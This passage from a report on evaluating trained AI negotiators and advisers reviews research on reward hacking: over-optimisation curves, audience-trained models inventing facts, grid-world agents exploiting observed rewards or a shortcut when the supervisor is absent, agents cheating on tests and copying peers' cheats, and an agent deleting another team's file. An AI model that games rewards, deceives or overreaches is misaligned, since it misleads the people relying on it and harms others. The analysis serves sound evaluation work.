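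8. **Analysis.** Name two main comparisons in advance: preference training against supervised training, and the task reward against the shuffled one. Pair the versions that grew from the same supervised copy, and treat each of the five pairs as one observation.

The plan needs 20 training runs, five for imitation and 15 for the three signals. Adding the unchanged model, the prompted model and the script gives 23 players to test. The adviser test also has two control groups, which bring it to 25 conditions. Together, the two tests have 48 conditions of 576 negotiations each, or 27,648 negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar paid about $0.07 for a negotiation between two leading models, so the negotiations would cost roughly $1,900, plus the cost of generating the advice. Training would probably cost far more.

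Before testing any trained version, the evaluator should run the unchanged model through the player test twice and compare the two sets of scores. The true difference is zero, so a clear gap would reveal a fault in the test. The evaluator should also use the evaluation code to score a sample of the training negotiations, which would have exposed the terms attached to the sellers' acceptances.

These comparisons distinguish outcomes that a single score would combine. If preference training raises ratings but not the value of the advice, it has improved only the proxy. If training on the task reward works no better than training on the shuffled reward, the model learned little from the payoff, even if it improved over its starting point. A version could also become a better adviser without becoming a better player, perhaps because it has learned to explain itself in a way this kind of advisee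 can follow.

A model advisee cannot replace people, so the best versions should then advise human negotiators. Here too, the number of training runs limits what the evaluator can learn, because a trained copy's quirks affect everyone it advises. Suppose the study needs the equivalent of 220 independent people per group, as in the earlier calculation for testing an adviser, and r is just 0.02. Each group would then need about 1,800 people with five trained copies, or about 390 with ten.

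## Finding reward hacking and reducing it

The basic sign of reward hacking is that the score used in training keeps rising while an independent measure of the goal stalls or falls. In the simulated shop, for example, customers' satisfaction approached its maximum as their true utility fell below zero. The independent measure must not be used in training, and its errors should differ from those of the training score. A second reward model fitted to the same shoppers' ratings would also have given the false claims high scores.

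### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this pattern. Because human judgements would have cost too much, the researchers replaced the human evaluators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

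They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true score R then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

α reflects how much quality the optimisation adds, and β how strongly over-optimisation takes it away. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n alone determines d. The values below use α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration.

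| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, then falls while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Picking the best of 22,000 answers works no better than picking the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

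Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. The drift penalty was less useful than its popularity suggests, because making it heavier had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

A gap between the two scores does not always mean that quality is falling. Suppose the trained score is the true quality plus random error. If both follow normal distributions, then

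expected true gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, answers that score 2 points above average are, on average, 1 point better. The score overstates the gain, but true quality still rises with the score, so a fall in true quality must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

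DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it produces the same hump. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. Under weak drift penalties, quality often peaked after the first quarter of the training data. Correcting for length did not remove the hump. The training loss and the models' accuracy at ranking pairs of answers were only weakly related to the quality of the summaries, so a developer who watched only those numbers would not know when to stop training. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a reward model's accuracy may not predict how well it works in training.

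### Selling to a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models are trained to write messages that an audience prefers. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for evaluation. In training, the model wrote two messages per item, and 20 simulated people commented on both and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 people from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

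The researchers compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same and also teaches the model to predict the audience's comments. The researchers always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

El and Zou report that sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election task, the model's vote share grew by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. In the social media task, engagement grew by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

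The first two pairings are misleading because each combines results from different trained models. The 6.3% comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, and it means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points above an even split. The 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The table below pairs each win rate with changes in the same trained model.

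| Task, model and method | Wins against the untrained model | What GPT-4o looked for | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen, rejection | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% |
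| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Populism | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection | 52.4% | Populism | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% |

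The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. In two of the checks it flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the other check. If each message counts as an independent observation, the only increase in the table that clearly exceeds chance is the disinformation in Qwen's posts, at about four standard errors. The problem rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, so the direction of the change was more consistent than its size.

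The questions that El and Zou gave GPT-4o also limit the finding. For sales, they asked whether the pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct. This is an odd test, because a pitch that invents a silicone case commits deception rather than recommending it. They counted any number missing from the source as disinformation, so the check flags true figures from elsewhere and misses false claims that contain no numbers. They counted charged phrases such as "take back" as populism, but these may be divisive without being false.

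Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 messages. But the sales sample had only ten pitches without misrepresentation, too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, about 10 of the 27 pitches flagged after text feedback would be false alarms.

The simulated customers were more reliable. El and Zou asked 38 people to compare pitches for 49 products, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But they didn't buy anything, so they couldn't discover a false claim or return the product. When the researchers replaced the simulated audiences' character sketches with details such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

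The experiment is good evidence that training a model on an audience's choices can make it invent facts, even when it is told not to, but only weak evidence that every gain in sales comes with a loss of honesty.

### Hidden scores in small grids

A stricter test gives the evaluator a score for the real goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a 2017 set of puzzles in which an agent moves around a small grid. A program calculates an observed reward, which the agent earns, and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile and got a hidden score of 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got 48.4.

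The prompts did not state the goal, so these results reflect both reward hacking and guesses about the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main problem, but adding them closed just over half of the gap between this model's score and the Thinking model's.

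A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it misidentified the switch as an item to collect.

The training results are clearer. The researchers used GRPO to train four models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. In the boat puzzle, the two largest models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. In another puzzle, where a supervisor punishes a shortcut only when the supervisor is present, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. Training therefore also helped with the real goal in that puzzle, but less than the observed reward suggested.

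Several standard fixes failed. Rewarding individual steps made no difference, and neither did showing the model more of its own history. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for varied output had no effect, and a larger one made the output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models find the shortcut at once and never try the better route, so training has nothing better to reinforce. A negotiator that accepts every deal in training would have the same problem, because training could not reinforce leaving, even when leaving can earn more.

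### Cheating rates in late 2026

The newest models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from the same test of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

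The 95% range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leaders mean little, but chance cannot explain a gap between 4% and 50%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, so the newer Opus 5.5 looks like a real improvement. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The scenarios are general agent tasks, so a low cheating rate does not show that a model gives honest advice in a negotiation.

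Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing another agent's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. A company whose negotiating agents learn from a shared record of past deals should therefore delete the cheats from it, because marking them as rejected offers little protection.

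### Telling a hack from an innocent change

Most symptoms of reward hacking have an innocent explanation too, and a good test gives different results under the two.

| Symptom | Innocent explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Answers grow longer as ratings rise | The extra text contains useful reasoning | Set one word limit for all versions and compare advice value; add filler to old answers and see whether ratings rise |
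| Flattery: the adviser endorses more of the advisee's plans | The plans are good | Attach opposite plans to the same facts; sound advice should stay the same |
| The adviser makes more false claims | It has misread or forgotten the facts | Ask for the same facts in a neutral question; suspect hacking if it answers correctly there and errs only where a false claim raises the score |
| Gains appear against only some opponents | Those opponents leave more room for improvement | Test the untrained version against the same opponents, and add several new ones from each model family |
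| The model uses a loophole in the code | The instructions appeared to allow it | State the rule clearly and repeat the test; rescore the same games with separately written code |
| The model refuses to walk away | A deal really is better than its alternative, or it misjudges the other side | Vary the stated value of walking away; compare the training reward for a bad deal with the reward for leaving |

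In the flattery test, the buyer's plan can contain information, since a buyer who intends to open at 60 may know something about the seller. The evaluator should therefore tell the adviser that the plan was drawn at random. If the recommended opening offer still moves towards 60 for a buyer who plans to open at 60, and towards 90 for one who plans to open at 90, the adviser is following the plan rather than the facts.

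When a model overpays instead of walking away, comparing the training rewards for the two choices usually shows whether it is reward hacking. If overpaying earned more than leaving, the model has exploited the reward. If it earned less, the failure is ordinary incompetence. If both earned zero, as in the bargaining reward that Bergemann and colleagues used, the reward gave the model no reason to leave.

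Loopholes are hard to count because somebody has to notice them. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds, since its automated monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. A negotiation test could include a file that appears to list the seller's secret limit and record every attempt to open it. This would measure only whether the model tries to open the file, and a model that ignores it may still exploit a flaw that nobody planted.

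### Reading the results

If training improves both the model's own play and the value of its advice, the model may have become better at strategic reasoning, but it could also have learned one simple trick. For example, an extreme opening offer may work whether the model makes it or recommends it. Evaluators can use the scripted player and adviser from the earlier plan to check for this.

When training improves a model's own play but not its advisee's results, the model may be giving poor recommendations, or the advisee may not be following good ones properly. To find out which, the evaluator can have a program carry out every recommendation exactly. Suppose the trained model earns 30 as a player, and its advisee earns 22 with the advice and 21 without. If the program also earns about 30, the recommendations are good and the problem is how the advisee uses them. If the program earns 22, the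 model plays well but gives poor recommendations.

A rise in ratings without a rise in payoff suggests that training improved only the proxy, provided the study was large enough to detect a change in payoff. With 64 people per group, an evaluator has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of half a standard deviation in ratings. Having the same chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in payoff takes about 400 people per group. A small study can therefore detect better ratings but miss a real improvement in payoff.

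The last pattern is a payoff that rises at other people's expense. Haggling over a price always has this effect, so it is not a hack if the goal was to get the advisee a better price, unless the goal also included honesty or fair treatment of the other side and the reward left those out. The evaluator should write down the goal before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to call any profitable behaviour intended. The report should give both sides' payoffs in money and the number of false statements.

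### Weighing the remedies

A developer with a small budget should start with penalties for breaking explicit constraints and a final test that isn't used to choose the model, since both are cheap. The other remedies cost more, and any of them can become a new proxy once a developer optimises for it.

A program can easily check whether a buyer has exceeded its limit. The buyer that learned to haggle over Amazon products lost a full point for any offer above its budget, and the rate of such offers fell from 10.4% to 0.1%. The experiment had no version without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the whole drop. Honesty is harder to define than a price limit. If a developer penalised every invented number, a model could switch to vague claims about "high-quality materials", which would still mislead customers but would not count as violations.

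Training against varied opponents makes it harder for a model to profit from one opponent's habits. It requires only modest extra resources if the total number of negotiations stays the same. The evidence that it helps is indirect. The seller that exploited its training setup gained only against a model related to the buyers it had trained with. A direct test would train some copies of a model against two opponents and others against ten, with the same number of negotiations for each copy. A model could still learn a separate trick for each of ten fixed opponents. The opponents may also share a weakness, since language models might give in to an extreme opening offer that would make a person end the conversation.

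Delayed feedback is the method best supported by evidence from people, because shoppers made better purchases when the model advising them was trained with hindsight. But it is slow, since the profit from business advice may take months to appear. A simulator is faster, but the adviser can learn to exploit its errors. Hindsight ratings also reward advice that succeeded by luck.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model in k rounds raises the final true score by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4, four rounds instead of one would raise it from 1.8 to 4.0. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test. New comparisons cannot correct an error that every evaluator makes, such as the shoppers' trust in a false claim.

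Early stopping means keeping the version that does best on an independent measure, even if the score used in training is still rising. The over-optimisation curves are a good reason to do this, and it requires one evaluation for each saved version. If quality falls from the start, early stopping can only show that the developer should not have trained the model at all.

Choosing the version with the best score also selects for luck. Suppose 20 saved versions are equally good, and each measured average has an independent standard error of 0.65, as in the earlier example with 400 negotiations. The highest-scoring version will look about 1.2 points better than it is. If the developer also adjusts the training whenever scores are disappointing, the training starts to optimize for this measure too.

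The developer should run the final test only after choosing the model, and should use new scenarios and opponents. This corrects for choosing a model that scored well by luck, but not for a badly chosen goal, because a model that earns a high payoff by lying will still pass a test that records only payoff. The model must also have no access to the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved evaluation tasks with information they were not supposed to have.

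A final test loses its value once its result influences the next round of training. A bargaining game test is easy to replace because a program can draw new price limits in seconds. But a test with human advisees needs new people each time, so developers will be tempted to reuse the old results.
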